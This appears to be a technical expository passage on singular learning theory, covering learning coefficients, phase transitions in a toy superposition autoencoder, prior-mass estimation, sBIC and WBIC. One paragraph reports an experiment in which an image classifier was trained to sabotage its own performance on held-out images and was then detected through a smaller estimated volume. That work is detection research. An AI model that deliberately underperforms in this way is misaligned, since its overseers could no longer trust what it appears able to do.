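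K = ½q² [(c − d)² + (q − c)²]

This loss is zero on the line q = 0, whatever c is, and at the single point q = c = d. On the line, the worker has no ability and circumstances make no difference. At the point, the worker has some ability, but circumstances happen to cancel it exactly. Jin calls such explanations narratives. The loss rises in one direction away from the line, so λ = ½ there, and in two directions away from the point, where λ = 1.

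Jin proves that the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the lowest local learning coefficient. After t observations, the odds favouring a best-fitting parameter with coefficient λ1 over one with a larger coefficient λ2 are of order t^(λ2 − λ1), up to logarithmic factors. Here both narratives fit perfectly, but the odds in favour of self-blame grow as √t. The constant factor matters at modest sample sizes. With d = ½ and a uniform prior, and ignoring sampling noise, the odds are about 0.095√t, which is only 3 to 1 after 1,000 observations and 95 to 1 after a million.

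The noise disappears because Jin assumes weak identification, which means that all best-fitting parameters give the same distribution. These parameters then have equal log likelihoods on every dataset, so the difference that would otherwise fluctuate by s√t is exactly zero. Jin also assumes the variance condition, which controls the fluctuations around each best-fitting parameter. Both assumptions hold automatically for a realizable source, but a non-realizable source can satisfy them too, so the theorem does not require an exact model.

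Ties in λ are harder to resolve. Jin also studies a worker who observes only one outcome with mean qc. The true mean is zero, so the best-fitting parameters form two lines that meet at q = c = 0, as in the abx network with a target slope of zero. The coefficient is ½ everywhere on the lines, but the multiplicity is 2 at the corner and 1 elsewhere. Jin proves that higher multiplicity breaks such a tie if the variance of the log likelihood ratio is small enough compared with its mean. When the multiplicities differ by one, the variance must be less than twice the mean. For a realizable source it is exactly twice the mean, so the general result narrowly fails to apply. A separate argument for this example shows that the posterior still concentrates at the corner, but the probability left elsewhere shrinks only as 1/log t.

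In a supplement, Jin drops the assumption of weak identification and allows a finite number of different distributions to tie for the best fit. The log likelihood ratio between two of them is then a random walk whose steps average zero, so its typical size after t observations is of order √t. The difference in the learning coefficient λ contributes only a term of order log t. Jin proves that the posterior never settles and comes arbitrarily close to certainty about each distribution infinitely often. The learning coefficient still selects among parameters that give the same distribution, but not between distributions.

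More data can therefore make λ matter less. Suppose two different functions tie exactly, one has a λ lower by 3, and s = 0.2. At n = 100, the simpler phase is ahead in practically every sample. At n = 10,000, its advantage is 27.6 against noise of 20, and it is ahead in 92 per cent of samples. At n = 1,000,000, its advantage is 41 against noise of 200, and it is ahead in only 58 per cent.

Jin conjectures that λ could select between distributions if the learner used a fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power below one. The power would have to shrink faster than log n/√n for the noise to become small next to the complexity term. A fixed power would not be enough because it only rescales the random walk.

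## 2023: prior mass and a test in a small network

The formula nL + λ log n leaves out the prior, which also affects the competition between phases. The prior determines each phase's share of the total prior probability, called its prior mass, and how much of that mass lies near the phase's best-fitting parameters. In 2023, Chen and colleagues were the first to check how much these effects matter in an actual network. They used a network small enough that they could work out its phases exactly and sample its posterior.

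### One constant from two effects

Suppose that a phase has prior mass V and that its posterior gathers around a point w*. Inside the phase, the normalised prior has density φ(w*)/V at that point. The phase's contribution to the marginal likelihood contains the product of the two,

V × φ(w*)/V = φ(w*)

so the mass cancels and only the original prior density at w* is left.

Most phases of a network gather around a set of equally good parameters instead of a point. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction that leads off this set, the Laplace approximation applies across the set, and an integral along it does the rest:

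Z_n ≈ exp(−nL) (2π/n)^λ ∫ φ(w) / √det H(w) dw

The integral runs over the set of best parameters, and H(w) contains only the curvatures across it. The local free energy, prior mass included, is then

F_n ≈ nL + λ log n + c, with c = −λ log 2π − log ∫ φ(w) / √det H(w) dw

The constant c depends on the prior, the length or area of the set, and the curvature around it. Where sets of solutions cross, c has a different formula and a log log n term appears, but the prior's contribution still doesn't grow with n.

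As n grows, a difference in λ eventually outweighs any difference in the constant term, but the n required can be very large. If two phases have the same loss, but one has λ lower by ½ and the other has a constant term lower by K, the phase with the lower λ takes over at n = exp(2K). This is about 400 examples for K = 3, 22,000 for K = 5 and 485 million for K = 10. Differences of this size can easily arise. Under a standard normal prior, −log φ(w) is half the squared length of the parameter vector plus a term that doesn't depend on w, so two solutions whose squared lengths differ by 20 give K = 10.

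### A network whose phases are polygons

Chen and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that tries to reproduce its own input, from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues built it to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In the version considered here, six inputs pass through two hidden dimensions. The function is

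f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a 2-by-6 matrix and b is a list of six biases, which makes 18 parameters. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane and belongs to one input. The data are simple: one of the six inputs, picked at random, takes a value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero.

If input j has the value μ, output i is μ times the dot product of arrows i and j, plus bias i, with negative results set to zero. A good solution makes each arrow's product with itself large and its products with the others small. Six arrows in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so every solution is a compromise, and the ones that Chen and colleagues found are regular polygons.

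In the 5-gon, five arrows of length 1.17 point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and their biases are −0.28. An input of 1 produces 1.09 at its own output and 0.14 at each of the two neighbours. The sixth input has no effect. In the 6-gon, all six arrows have length 1.32 and the biases are −0.62. An input of 1 produces 1.13 at its own output and 0.25 at each neighbour, and an input below 0.35 produces nothing.

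| Phase | Loss (mean squared error) | λ | ½‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.624 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.378 |

Most of the 5-gon's loss comes from the input it ignores. That input is active a sixth of the time and its average square when active is ⅓, so ignoring it adds 1/18, or 0.0556, to the loss. The five represented inputs together add only 0.013. The 6-gon represents all six inputs, each a little less accurately than the 5-gon represents its five, but its total loss is lower.

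### Counting free directions

In both cases, λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically, since free directions add nothing.

For the 6-gon, rotating all six arrows together is the only movement that leaves the loss unchanged. The other 17 of the 18 directions change it, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. The 5-gon can also rotate, and the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can vary without changing the loss, as long as the bias is negative enough to keep the sixth output at zero and the arrow is too short to trigger any other output. That leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7. Forming a sixth corner fixes those three parameters, which raises λ by 3/2.

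A variant called the 5⁺-gon shows that extra complexity doesn't always lower the loss much. Its sixth arrow is zero and its sixth bias is 1/12, the average value of the ignored input. This constant lowers the loss from 0.06874 to 0.06180 but fixes the same three parameters, so λ is 8.5, as high as the 6-gon's. With prior terms included, the 5⁺-gon would overtake the 5-gon only at about n = 1,600, long after the 6-gon had overtaken both.

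### The predicted switch

From the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the loss falls by 0.02055, λ rises by 1.5, and the prior term ½‖w‖² rises by 2.7535, because the 6-gon's arrows and biases are larger. Chen and colleagues therefore expect equal free energies where

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.7535

The solution is n = 601. Without the prior term, it would be about 445, so this constant delays the switch by about a third even though it is negligible in the limit.

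The prediction depends on the width of the prior, which was a choice. Halving the prior's standard deviation would multiply the last term of the same equation by four and move the switch to about 1,040. Doubling it would move the switch to about 485. Neither change would affect the loss or λ.

### Sampling the posterior

To see where the posterior lies, Chen and colleagues sampled it with the No-U-Turn sampler (NUTS), a Markov chain method that uses the gradient of the log posterior to make long moves. The prior was standard normal. For each n they generated ten datasets, and for each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points. Each chain ran for 500 warm-up steps and then 5,000 more, of which they kept every tenth, giving 3,000 parameter vectors per dataset.

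They sorted these vectors by how many arrows form corners of the convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains all six) and how many biases are positive. A vector with five corners and no positive bias counts as a 5-gon. A vector can meet these criteria without resembling a regular pentagon, so they also plotted the samples in two dimensions, using a distance that ignores rotation and the order of the arrows, and inspected members of each cluster.

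The 5-gon was the most common phase up to about n = 600, and the 6-gon was the most common from about n = 700. Inspection of clusters at n = 500 and n = 700 confirmed that the dominant phase had changed. With the same network, prior and kind of data, the posterior moved from a simpler solution to a more accurate one as the dataset grew. This result applies to the posterior, and training the same network by gradient descent is a different experiment.

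This method works only in a fairly narrow range of n. Below n = 400, the posterior spreads out, more samples fall near the boundaries between regions, and 4-gons with higher losses appear, which the sorting doesn't distinguish. Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the curves there. At n = 4,000, most chains stayed near the phase they had reached during warm-up. Several were stuck in the 5⁺-gon, and the measured share of 6-gons mostly reflected how many chains had happened to start at 6-gons.

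Results from two smaller versions of the network agreed qualitatively with the formula. With four inputs, four perpendicular arrows reproduce the data exactly, so the 4-gon should dominate at every n, and it did. With five inputs, the posterior switched from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. This is a weak test of the timing because the loss isn't smooth at the 4-gon. There, λ ranges from 4 to 5.5 depending on the direction of approach, so the formula puts the switch anywhere between about n = 190 and n = 380.

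### A factor of one half

The predicted switch at 601 and the observed switch between 600 and 700 may be for different posteriors, so their apparent agreement may be misleading.

Chen and colleagues define the probability of an input x as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), so the negative log likelihood is half the squared error plus a constant. But the losses in their table and in the equation that gives 601 are the full squared error. Their derivation drops the ½ along with the terms that don't depend on w, even though the ½ multiplies the squared error, which does depend on w.

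It matters which version the sampler used. The appendix on sampling states that the likelihood was the one with the ½. The code could differ from that description, in which case 601 is the right number to compare. Taken at its word, though, the experiment had a loss difference of only 0.01028 per example, and the equation becomes

0.01028 n = 1.5 log n + 2.7535

with the solution n = 1,317. On this reading the formula predicts a switch at twice the observed sample size. Leaving out the prior term gives 1,010, which is still too high.

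### The constants that the prediction leaves out

The prior term is only one part of c. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constant terms are poorly understood and assume that the prior term is the largest. One can estimate the other terms in this network, and some are larger than the prior term.

The polygons' symmetric copies matter little. Up to rotation, there are 5! = 120 ways to assign six inputs to the corners of a hexagon. For the 5-gon there are 6 × 4! = 144, since any of the six inputs can be the ignored one. The ratio of 1.2 favours the 5-gon by 0.18 in free energy, but the 6-gon traces out a longer circle as it rotates, which cancels this advantage.

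Curvature has a much larger effect. The second derivatives at both polygons, with the ½ in the likelihood, give a constant of about 4.3 in the 6-gon's favour. The loss rises gently in many directions, so the three parameters that the 6-gon fixes can vary considerably more than the term 1.5 log n suggests.

The 5-gon's prior term of 3.624 is for a single member of the family, the one in which the sixth arrow and bias are zero. Its free energy depends on the prior probability that these three free parameters fall anywhere in the harmless range. In the limit of large n, this probability is only 1.4 per cent. The loss rises very slowly just outside the range, so at n = 650 the effective probability is nearer 6 per cent, which adds about 2.8 to the 5-gon's free energy.

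One more effect favours the 5-gon, and it grows with the sample size n. The region of 5-gons contains six kinds of solution, one for each input that the network can ignore. All six have the same population loss, but on a given dataset the loss is lowest for the solution that ignores the least frequent input. In 650 examples each input appears about 108 times on average, and the rarest of the six about 95 times. The resulting gain is about 1.6 at n = 650 and grows roughly as √n. Nagayasu and Watanabe analysed this case, in which different functions tie for the lowest population loss. Because of the tie, the region of 5-gons also violates the variance condition that Chen and colleagues assume for every phase.

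The table collects the predictions for both versions of the likelihood.

| Terms included | Switch if the sampler used the full squared error | Switch if it used half |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and λ | 445 | 1,010 |
| Also the prior density at each polygon | 601 | 1,317 |
| Also curvature, the 5-gon's family and the choice of ignored input | roughly 400 | roughly 700 |

The last row is rough. An error of 1 in the sum of the constants would move the figure of 700 by about 150 examples. The quadratic approximation is also poor at these sample sizes in the 6-gon's flattest direction, where larger arrows and more negative biases nearly compensate for each other. The observed switch could also be off by perhaps 50 to 100 examples, because there were only ten datasets per sample size.

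Still, it is most plausible that the sampler did use the ½ and that 601 came out so close because the missing ½ and the missing constants roughly cancelled. The experiment remains good evidence that the switch happens, goes from low λ to high λ, and occurs at hundreds of examples rather than tens or tens of thousands. It is much weaker evidence that loss, λ and prior density are enough to predict when it happens.

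The cluster plot for the largest sample size, n = 1,000, fits this reading. At that size the original equation gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the 6-gon, which would leave about two 5-gons among 3,000 samples. The plot, which shows one dataset, has a small but distinct cluster of 5-gons. Chance differences between datasets could also explain the cluster.

### Measuring prior mass directly

No one can list the phases of a large network or work out its second derivatives by hand. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead directly estimate how likely it is that a network drawn at random from the initialisation distribution would behave like a particular trained network.

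Their neighbourhood consists of every point that can be reached from the trained parameters, called the anchor, along a straight line on which the network's behaviour never changes by more than a set tolerance. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the anchor's predictions and those of the altered network, usually with a tolerance of 0.01 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

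To estimate the neighbourhood's volume, they pick random directions and use bisection to find the distance r at which each line leaves the neighbourhood. For a network with d parameters, the volume is a known constant times the average of r^d. For a Gaussian prior, they replace r^d with an integral of the prior density along the line.

The average is correct in principle but useless with only a modest number of directions. In Scherlis and Belrose's smallest network, which has 4,810 parameters, a line that is one per cent longer than another contributes 6 × 10²⁰ times as much. Nearly all of the volume therefore lies along rare, long directions that random sampling misses. Scherlis and Belrose sample more often in directions that seem flat, and correct for the bias this introduces. They judge flatness from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps. This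 raised the estimates considerably, which is an improvement because the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^(−m). The estimates are still too low by an unknown amount.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about twelve orders of magnitude per parameter. This contributes about 830 million nats to the free energy.

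The polygon network's 2.75 is very small compared with numbers of this size. Suppose that two solutions of such a model differed by one per cent in this term, or 8.3 million nats, and that the less probable one had a loss lower by 0.01 per token. It would then take 830 million tokens for the posterior probability of the better-fitting solution to overtake the other's. It is not known whether real competing solutions differ by one per cent or by far less, and a lower bound with an error of unknown size is not enough to determine this.

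Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters and gave one of them an extra incentive to do badly on a set of held-out images. Both fitted the ordinary training images well. As expected, the sabotaged network ended with the smaller estimated volume, even though the images used to measure it were not the ones it had learned to get wrong. Its volume had been larger than the other network's earlier in training, but the order reversed after about 30,000 steps, around the time its loss on the images it was trained to get wrong diverged strongly from its loss on the validation images. In both the classifier and Pythia, the estimated volume tended to shrink during training.

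### A finite volume is not an exponent

Scherlis and Belrose measure the volume at a tolerance ε above zero, so their measurement, unlike the exponent λ, includes the constant factor.

A solution with a lower λ can have a smaller volume at a given tolerance. Suppose that at tolerance ε, solution A has volume 10^(−6) ε² and solution B has volume ε³. A has the lower λ, but at a tolerance of 0.01, A's volume is 10^(−10) and B's is 10^(−6), which is 10,000 times as large. A has the larger volume only at tolerances below one in a million.

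For the posterior, the relevant tolerance is about 1/n, where n is the number of examples. If the anchor reproduces the data source exactly, the divergence from the anchor equals the excess loss, and a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 100 examples. A million examples would require a tolerance of 10^(−6). At that level, rounding errors made the search for the edge of the neighbourhood fail in the image classifier. If the anchor is not exact, the correspondence is looser, because a function can have an equally low loss while behaving very differently from the anchor.

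Repeating the measurement at several tolerances should give the exponent from the slope. When Scherlis and Belrose did this, the slope at small tolerances was close to d/2, the value for a regular model, whereas published estimates of λ for networks are well below d/2. They suspect the discrepancy arose because they used the divergence instead of the training loss, or because the Gaussian prior cuts off flat directions.

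The sampling method alone may explain this result. Along any fixed line on which the divergence has some curvature, however slight, the distance to the edge shrinks as √ε. Each line's contribution to the volume then shrinks as ε^(d/2), and so does the average over any finite number of lines. The same would happen with the hyperbola of the abx network, whose true exponent is ½. A line drawn at random from a point on the hyperbola is almost never tangent to it, so at small enough tolerances a finite sample of lines would give a slope of 1.

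## From 2023: how selection inside one network differs from choosing between separate models

Chen and colleagues named the competition between phases "internal model selection" in 2023. Statisticians already compared separate models by free energy, and the paper applied the same principle to regions of a single model.

The arithmetic carries over exactly. If a statistician considers K separate models, the total probability of the data is

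P(M_1) Z(M_1) + … + P(M_K) Z(M_K)

where P(M_k) is the prior probability of model k and Z(M_k) is its marginal likelihood. Each model's posterior probability is its share of this sum. A network's marginal likelihood is the same kind of sum, with a phase's prior mass in place of P(M_k). In both sums, each term is an average of the likelihood over a prior, so a worse fit can win if it occupies more volume. A statistician could even merge the separate models into one large model by adding a parameter k that picks the model in use, and the original models would then be its phases.

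The analogy is weaker on where the prior odds come from, what separates the candidates, how their complexities differ and who does the selecting.

### Where the prior odds come from

A statistician comparing a straight line with a quadratic chooses the prior odds of the two models directly, and changing those odds from 1:1 to 10:1 does not change the prior over either model's parameters. The designer of a neural network chooses only an architecture and a prior over its weights, which together determine the prior mass of every phase.

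Suppose a network multiplies its input by one, two or three weights in a row. Each weight has a uniform prior, with its range set so that the overall slope can lie anywhere between −4 and 4. The prior probability that the slope is within ½ of zero is 12.5 per cent with one weight, 38 per cent with two and 66 per cent with three. Adding weights makes slopes near zero more probable, although the designer never stated a preference for them.

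Such odds are hard to defend as anyone's beliefs. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, argues that a single weight in a singular model has no fixed meaning, so no one can use it to express prior knowledge about the data source. Watanabe therefore treats the prior as part of the model, to be tested and tuned with the rest. Tuning it for one pair of phases affects all the others. A narrower Gaussian prior, for example, penalises every solution with large weights.

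### What separates the candidates

Separate models are distinct by definition, even if they share some functions. The zero function, for example, belongs to both f(x) = wx and f(x) = abx and contributes to the marginal likelihood of each. Phases are neighbouring parts of one parameter space, and Chen and colleagues use the word "rather loosely". The prior masses of all the phases always add up to one. Splitting a phase in two leaves the network's marginal likelihood unchanged, whereas adding a model to a statistician's list takes prior probability away from the others.

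When choosing between separate models, the list of models also exists before the data, whereas phases depend on the loss and therefore on the data source. For example, when the target slope of the abx network changes from 1 to 0, the two branches of optimal parameters become a pair of crossing lines, although the network and its prior stay the same.

The two cases also differ in complexity, because regular models have different numbers of parameters d, while all phases of one network share the same d. The 5-gon and the 6-gon both have 18 parameters, so Schwarz's criterion gives each a penalty of 9 log n. The 5-gon has an advantage that grows with n only because its learning coefficient is 7, compared with 8.5 for the 6-gon.

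### No one has to choose

A statistician often picks one model and discards the rest. Bayesian model averaging instead keeps all the models and weights their predictions by posterior probability. A network's posterior averages over phases in the same way, without anyone listing them. If the odds between two phases are 3 to 1, their predictions get weights of three quarters and one quarter.

A drawback of this is that a posterior can move from one phase to another without anyone noticing, whereas a statistician who changes models knows about the change. Watanabe warns that such jumps make it difficult to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong.

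### The zero function as a model and as a phase

A nested example shows how much the setting matters. The data are pure noise around zero, with the same noise and inputs as before, and we compare three models. The first has no parameters and always outputs zero. The second is f(x) = wx, with a uniform prior on w between −4 and 4. The third is f(x) = abx, with uniform priors on a and b between −2 and 2, so its slope ab also ranges from −4 to 4.

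The table gives each model's free energy minus that of the zero model, ignoring sampling noise. The noise would lower the figures for the other two models by about half a unit on average.

| Model | Growing terms | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f(x) = wx | ½ log n | 3.5 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| f(x) = abx | ½ log n − log log n | 2.0 | 2.9 | 5.9 |

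With equal prior odds and n = 1,000, the zero model has 94 per cent of the posterior probability, abx has 5 per cent and wx has 1 per cent. The statistician can therefore become nearly certain that the slope is exactly zero.

The abx network alone can never give a slope of exactly zero a positive probability, however much data it sees, because the parameters that produce that slope lie on the two axes, which have no area. Only the region around the axes can gain weight. After 1,000 examples, a slope of 0.03 lowers the total log likelihood by less than half a unit, so parameters with such slopes keep most of their weight.

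The free energy depends on how much prior probability lies on slopes within 1/√n of zero. At n = 1,000, this probability is 4.6 per cent in abx and 0.8 per cent in wx. At n = 1,000,000, it is 0.23 per cent in abx and 0.025 per cent in wx. Both probabilities approach zero as n grows, but the ratio between them increases, here from about 6 to 9. This increase appears in the free energy as the term −log log n.

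One can also express the difference through the prior over slopes. The uniform prior on a and b gives a slope c the density (1/8) log(4/|c|), whereas wx gives every slope the density 1/8. The abx density rises without limit near zero and falls below 1/8 once |c| exceeds about 1.47. A network that favours simple functions gives less prior density to others, so for a true slope of 3, abx has a higher free energy than wx by about 1.2.

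Larger networks show the same effect. In *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer list learning coefficients for linear maps from three inputs to five outputs. The rank of a map is the smallest number of hidden units a linear network needs to compute it. The next table compares the smallest adequate model with a network with three hidden units. The last column uses only the terms that grow with n.

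| True rank | λ in the smallest adequate model | λ in the three-unit network | Extra free energy in the three-unit network at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 (m = 2) | 29.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Unused capacity increases λ, but by much less than the parameter count suggests, since the three-unit network has 24 parameters and d/2 is 12. The preference for simplicity is also weaker inside the three-unit network, where λ rises by only 3 as the true rank goes from 0 to 3, compared with 7.5 across the separate models.

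### A penalty that depends on the answer

The table also shows that λ depends on the true rank. This is a practical problem because a statistician needs λ to choose a rank by free energy.

Drton and Plummer demonstrate this dependence with a mixture of two bell curves, which has three unknown parameters (two centres and a mixing weight). They simulated 200 datasets at each of six sample sizes between 50 and 100. When the data came from a genuine mixture, the free energy, measured relative to the true distribution, grew by about 1.49 log n, close to the theoretical 1.5 log n. When the data came from a single bell curve, it grew by about 0.81 log n, compared with 0.75 log n in theory. The correct penalty is therefore half as large if the second component does not exist, but whether it exists is the question under study.

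Deriving more formulas for λ does not remove the circularity. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) derives λ and m for a family of models of test responses, but the formulas depend on the true response probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

Drton and Plummer's solution, the singular Bayesian information criterion (sBIC), averages over the possible answers. For each model and each of its submodels, they approximate the marginal likelihood as if the source were a typical member of that submodel. They then weight these approximations by the submodels' posterior probabilities. These weights are unknown, so they substitute the approximate marginal likelihoods for them and solve the resulting equations.

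For the two models f(x) = 0 and f(x) = abx, with equal prior odds, only one equation needs solving:

Z_1 = (Z_0 · P log n / √n + Z_1 · P / √n) / (Z_0 + Z_1)

Here Z_0 is the likelihood of the zero function, P is the highest likelihood that abx can reach, and Z_1, the unknown, is the approximation for abx. The factor log n / √n is correct if the true slope is zero, and 1/√n is correct otherwise. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation in Z_1 with one positive solution. At n = 1,000, the penalty −log(Z_1/P) is 1.7 if the fitted slope is 0.03, 2.9 if it is 0.1 and 3.45 if it is 0.15. As evidence for a nonzero slope accumulates, the penalty rises from near 1.5, the value for a zero slope, to 3.45, the value for any other slope.

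With more models, the statistician solves one such quadratic at a time, starting from the smallest model. In simulations with 15 inputs, 10 outputs and a true rank of 5, sBIC selected the right rank in the vast majority of datasets at n = 300. Schwarz's criterion almost always selected a rank of 3 or 4.

Drton and Plummer motivate the sBIC equations heuristically, but they prove that the result differs from the true log marginal likelihood by only a bounded amount if one of the models is correct and some further conditions hold. A model's score can depend on which smaller models are among the candidates, and it also depends on the prior. In tests on data with four hidden classes, the version of sBIC that corresponds to a uniform prior on class sizes nearly always selected six classes, the largest number allowed.

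Some statisticians avoid the problem by aiming to recover the smallest of the best-fitting models, which need not be the one that the marginal likelihood favours. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that, under explicit assumptions, Schwarz's criterion can still do this for factor analysis models as n grows.

### Watanabe's WBIC

In the 2012 paper, Watanabe defines an alternative, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), that does not require a table of learning coefficients. WBIC is the average of nL_n(w) over a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power β = 1/log n.

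The free energy at power β is −log ∫ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw. It is zero at β = 0, and its rate of change with β is the average of nL_n(w) over the posterior at that power. The ordinary free energy, at β = 1, is therefore the mean of these averages between β = 0 and β = 1. Since the average falls as β rises, it equals the ordinary free energy at exactly one power, and Watanabe proves that this power approaches 1/log n. At that power the average is about nL_n(w_0) + λ log n. Sampling accounts for the volume of good parameters, so this method doesn't require knowing λ beforehand.

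Watanabe tested WBIC on linear maps from six inputs to six outputs, with a true rank of 3 and 500 examples. It chose the right rank in all 100 datasets.

WBIC estimates the smaller terms less precisely. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) points out that the expected value of WBIC contains no log log n term, so WBIC does not capture the advantage of a higher multiplicity, which grows with n. In the abx network, the free energy is lower for c = 0 than for c = 1 by 1.4 at n = 1,000 and by 1.9 at n = 1,000,000. Without sampling noise, the corresponding gaps in WBIC are 0.8 and 0.9, and they level off near 1.

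WBIC also omits any constant factor in the prior, because it is an average of losses. If the prior for f(x) = wx covers −400 to 400 instead of −4 to 4, the free energy rises by 4.6 but WBIC stays practically the same. For some models, WBIC has random error too. If the source is realizable, the standard deviation of this error can be up to about √(½ λ log n), which is 21 for λ = 100 and n = 10,000.

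*Learning under Singularity* (2024) reports that WBIC has difficulty with large samples and that sBIC is limited because few learning coefficients are known. It proposes a new criterion to improve on both.

### Does the circularity return for phases?

This problem arises only when someone wants to predict which phase will dominate. The posterior itself is unaffected, because its density is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and λ does not appear in that formula.

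Chen and colleagues knew the data source for the polygon network and could derive λ for each phase. To follow networks during training, they used the estimator of Lau and colleagues, which is based on a local version of WBIC. This estimator needs only the data, so it avoids the circularity that Drton and Plummer faced.

However, the estimate describes the loss at the current sample size, and a forecast requires λ at a larger one. With n = 1,000 and β = 1/log n, the flattened posterior is about as broad as an ordinary posterior after 145 examples. In the abx network, the flattened posterior barely distinguishes a slope of 0.05 from zero, although 10,000 examples would easily separate them. The estimate also leaves out prior mass, for the same reason that WBIC leaves out the width of a prior.

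The posterior probability of a phase depends on all the phases in the network, but a researcher who has measured one phase of a large network does not know how many others exist. This is a further difference from choosing between separate models, where the statistician knows which models are on the list.

### Lowest free energy and best prediction

Watanabe cautions that the phase with the lowest free energy does not always predict best. In the earlier example, B predicted better than A from n = 150, but A kept the higher posterior probability until about n = 1,042.

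The two formulas give the length of the delay. Expected losses on the next example, L + λ/n, are equal when n = Δλ/ΔL, where Δλ and ΔL are the sizes of the differences in λ and L. If their constants are equal, the free energies match when n = (Δλ/ΔL) log n. So the n at which the posterior switches to B is larger by a factor of log n, about 7 here, than the n at which B becomes the better predictor. B's disadvantage in free energy is largest at n = 150, where it reaches 12.0, because B predicts worse until then. B needs nearly 900 more examples to make up the difference.

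If A and B were separate models, a statistician interested in prediction could instead use Watanabe's WAIC, which estimates the expected loss on new data. WAIC is the training loss of the averaged prediction plus the posterior variance of each example's log likelihood, averaged over the examples. On average, WAIC would favour B from about n = 150.

With a single network's posterior, the user cannot choose the criterion in this way, but could change the prior or sharpen the likelihood. Raising the likelihood to the seventh power would move the switch to about n = 149, though it would also change the predictions within each phase.

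Free energy and expected loss favor the same phase when two phases have the same lowest loss and the sample is large enough that only the growing terms separate them. The expansions in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) show that a lower λ reduces both quantities. When λ is equal, a higher multiplicity m reduces the expected loss through the term −(m − 1)/(n log n). For the zero function at n = 1,000, the excess loss to this order is 0.00036 in abx and 0.0005 in wx.

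### "Internal model" as a term

In singular learning theory, an "internal model" is a region of parameter space. Rohan Hitchcock and colleagues use the term in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* for the distinct regions where posterior probability concentrates. Elsewhere in AI research, the term often means a representation of the world inside a network.

They also apply it to a network trained in the ordinary way. They take a parameter w* from the training run and place a prior around it, proportional to exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). A larger γ concentrates the prior more tightly around w*. They call the result the "local Bayesian model" of w*.

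This differs from the 2023 usage, in which Chen and colleagues' phases share one prior, fixed before training, and compete for posterior probability. A local Bayesian model's prior is centred on w* after training has found it, so the model's free energy does not give the odds against other phases.

This is not an obstacle for Hitchcock and colleagues, because they study how one solution responds to changes in the data. One of their networks, a transformer with 15 million parameters, learned to predict grids of occupied and empty sites. In every grid, a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. The local model's response to changes in density suggested that the paths would be easier to learn from sparser grids. Networks retrained on data weighted towards sparse grids did learn them faster.

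The Gaussian prior never falls to zero, so the model is local only in practice. Suppose another solution lies at a distance of 3 from w* and has a loss lower by 0.01. With γ = 100, the log prior density there is 450 lower than at w*. If the two regions have similar volumes, the distant solution would hold most of the "local" posterior's mass once nβ exceeded about 45,000.

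## 2023 to 2026: phase comparison applied to networks trained by gradient descent

The free energy formula describes the posterior at a sample size n. A training run has one parameter vector at a time and moves it step by step, often on a fixed dataset, so n may not change. The posterior can shift its weight between distant phases because it covers both from the start, whereas gradient descent has to travel from one to the other, with each step depending only on the slope at the current point.

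Lee and colleagues describe the usual way around this gap, which is to model the optimiser as an idealised Bayesian learner, use singular learning theory to predict that learner's transitions, and test the predictions on networks trained by gradient descent. The method relies on the assumption that the two kinds of learning are similar, and the support for that assumption depends on what each experiment measured.

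### Noise as a link between training and the posterior

The best theoretical argument for the assumption concerns gradient descent with added noise. If every gradient step includes the slope of the log prior and the right amount of Gaussian noise, the long-run distribution of the parameters is the posterior. According to *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026), this scheme differs from plain SGD only in its noise. SGD's noise comes from the random choice of batches and has more structure than Gaussian noise.

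The long-run behaviour can take a very long time to appear, however. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studies the earlier effect of Gaussian noise on a network that has already reached zero loss. One example is the loss w1²w2⁴ from the earlier table, whose minima have λ = ½ along the axis w1 = 0 and λ = ¼ along the axis w2 = 0. Suppose the parameters start on the first axis. Noise keeps moving w1 away from zero, which raises the loss more where |w2| is large and the valley is narrow. The average effect is a push of about −2/w2 along the axis, towards the wider part of the valley. The push grows without limit near the origin. The parameters reach the origin, pass onto the second axis and from then on move only along it.

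Larsson derives the same kind of movement for any analytic loss. Noise carries the parameters towards lower λ and, if λ is equal, towards higher multiplicity. This movement is a candidate for the limiting behaviour at small learning rates, but Larsson has not proved that the noisy process converges to it. The derivation assumes equal noise in every direction and excludes ReLU networks, whose loss is not analytic. The movement is also slow, since at a learning rate of 0.001 one unit of time in the limiting process corresponds to about a million training steps. Because the path stays within a connected set of minima, this mechanism cannot explain a jump between separate phases.

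### Staircases without a posterior

A more serious objection is that gradient descent can learn in stages for reasons that have nothing to do with free energy. The abx network gives the simplest case. If a and b start equal and small, following the gradient in continuous time makes their product p obey

dp/dt = 2p(c − p)

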